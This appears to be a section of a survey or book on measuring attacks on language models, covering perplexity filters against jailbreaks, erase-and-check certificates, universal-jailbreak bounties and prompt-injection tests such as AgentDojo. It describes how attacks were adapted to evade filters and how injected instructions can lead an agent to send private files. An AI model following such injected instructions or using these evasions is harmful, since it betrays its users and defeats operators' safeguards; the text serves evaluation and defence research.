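Boreiko and colleagues tried to give jailbreaks a limit that plays the part of the norm ball. Instead of the distance from an original, they limit how improbable a prompt's wording is. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of about a trillion. The probability that token b follows token a is

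P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs),

with a small adjustment for pairs that never occur. The perplexity of a stretch of text is the geometric mean of 1/P over its pairs, so rarer pairs make it higher. A prompt is allowed only if every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text in a separate sample met.

Eight tokens form seven adjacent pairs. If each pair has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity is 100,000 and the prompt breaks the rule. If six pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and one has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity is only 1,000, so the rule allows an occasional strange pair.

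This perplexity budget is better justified than the 8/255 limit on image perturbations because a defender can enforce it. A chatbot's operator can calculate the perplexity of every prompt and reject those above the threshold, which would force an attacker to stay within the budget. A website that receives a photograph can't enforce a norm ball because it has no original to compare the photograph with.

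The filter stopped nearly all prompts from the original versions of the two strongest attacks. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks to evade it. Averaged over ten models, the best attack succeeded on 89% of requests without the filter and 82% with it. A stricter threshold, which would reject 5% of ordinary text, kept that attack's success rate below about 25% on one Llama 2 model in a test with 50 requests.

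Boreiko and colleagues also tried a limit based on the target model's own probabilities. The best attack reached the same 62% success rate on Llama 2 under either limit, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation when the limit used the model's own probabilities. They prefer counting pairs, partly because a model can look more secure than it is if attacking it just takes more computation.

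The budget does not account for the prompt's meaning. A forbidden request in plain English passes because the filter is meant only to remove odd text. A judge model still determines whether the attack succeeded. What counts as ordinary text also depends on the collection. The filter rejected 0.3% of the test requests in English, but 29.0% in German translation and 68.7% in Finnish.

### Certificates for added tokens

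Another way to restore a precise limit is to count the tokens an attacker adds to a forbidden request. Aounon Kumar and others proposed one such method, erase-and-check, in 2023. In its simplest form, a safety filter checks the whole prompt and every version with up to 20 tokens removed from the end, and rejects the prompt if it flags any version as harmful. If an attacker has added at most 20 tokens to the end of a request, one of those 21 versions is the original request. If the filter catches 90% of forbidden requests as first worded, erase-and-check will therefore catch at least 90% of them after any such addition.

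Like a norm-ball certificate, this guarantee holds however clever the attacker is. A program can also detect whether a prompt was rejected, so nobody has to score an answer. But the guarantee is again defined relative to an original input, which the attacker doesn't need to start from. If the attacker rewords the request instead of adding tokens to it, the certificate doesn't apply. Extending it to tokens inserted anywhere takes a lot of computation, since removing up to three tokens from any positions in a 100-token prompt gives 166,751 versions to check. Harmless prompts are also more likely to be rejected, because each one has to pass many checks instead of one.

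### Bounties with a fixed list of questions

Some bounties do not limit the input but set a stricter winning condition. The organiser fixes a list of forbidden questions and pays only for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer all of them. This excludes lucky successes on one badly protected question, and everyone knows in advance which answers count. As in the bird-or-bicycle contest, outsiders look for failures, and a single winning entry defeats the defence.

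The condition is also stricter than many attackers need. A method that gets each of ten questions answered with probability 90%, independently, will get all ten answered in a single run only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. One dangerous answer may be enough for an attacker, so a bounty can go unclaimed even if the model's safeguards have failed on many individual questions. Someone still has to judge whether each answer is detailed and correct enough, and whether the attacker supplied any of it. A short list may also miss subjects on which the model is more vulnerable.

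### Forbidden actions that a program can check

Prompt injection comes closest to having a clear winning condition. Many language models now work as agents, which read web pages or emails and use tools on a person's behalf. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of its user's. If the attacker wants the agent to send a private file to an outside address, a program can check the outgoing mail to see whether it did. A program can also check whether the agent finished the user's task, which reveals when a defence stops attacks only by making the agent do nothing.

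Rando and colleagues say researchers can measure both results precisely in AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and others released in 2024. Unlike with jailbreaks, researchers can judge the model's actions against the user's task. Sending a file is harmless if the user asked for it and an attack if the instruction came only from a web page, and the test's designer knows which is the case.

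The attacker's input is still unlimited, and most known attacks are written by hand, so a low success rate may mean only that nobody tried the right text. Designers also have to build every task and tool in a simulated environment, which takes a lot of work. Rando and colleagues say that many studies use a language model to judge the outcome for simplicity, which brings back the scoring problem. A program can check only for actions that its designers thought to forbid. An agent would pass if it sent nothing and instead gave its user a summary slanted by the attacker.
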